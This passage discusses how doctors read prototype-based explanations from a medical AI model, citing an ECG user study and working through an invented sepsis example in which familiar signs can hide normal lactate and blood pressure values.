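Suresh and colleagues cite a 1999 paper in which Caruana and others argued that medical training prepares doctors to understand case-based explanations because it emphasises individual cases. The ECG study fits this argument. Ten of the 14 participants used the neighbours to reason about medically meaningful features, such as the P-wave, while many struggled to connect the highlights with a diagnosis.

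Being good at recognising cases can also mislead a doctor, because a few striking features may make a case look familiar. In this invented example, a model with two prototypes assesses a patient for sepsis, in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. The typical spreads of the columns are 1 °C for temperature, 20 beats per minute for heart rate, 5 units for white cell count, 1.5 mmol/L for lactate and 20 mmHg for blood pressure.

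| | New patient | Sepsis prototype | Healthy prototype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature (°C) | 38.4 | 38.6 | 36.8 |
| Heart rate (beats per minute) | 112 | 116 | 72 |
| White cells (10⁹ per litre) | 14 | 15 | 7 |
| Lactate (mmol/L) | 1.1 | 4.1 | 1.0 |
| Systolic blood pressure (mmHg) | 128 | 88 | 125 |
| Squared distance to the new patient | | 8.12 | 8.55 |

The model predicts sepsis because the sepsis prototype is slightly closer to the patient. A doctor who sees only that prototype and reads from the top finds a fever, a fast pulse and a high white cell count, all close to the patient's values. Because this pattern is familiar, she may accept the prediction before she reaches the last two rows, lactate and blood pressure. The patient's values for both are normal, and the first three signs are also common in infections without sepsis.

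A doctor's experience helps if the display draws her attention to the right rows. Sorting them by the size of the scaled difference would put lactate and blood pressure first, because each is two typical spreads away from the sepsis prototype. Adding the healthy prototype would show that the patient is almost equally far from both prototypes. A doctor who knows what an ordinary infection looks like could then work out that the model has no prototype for one.
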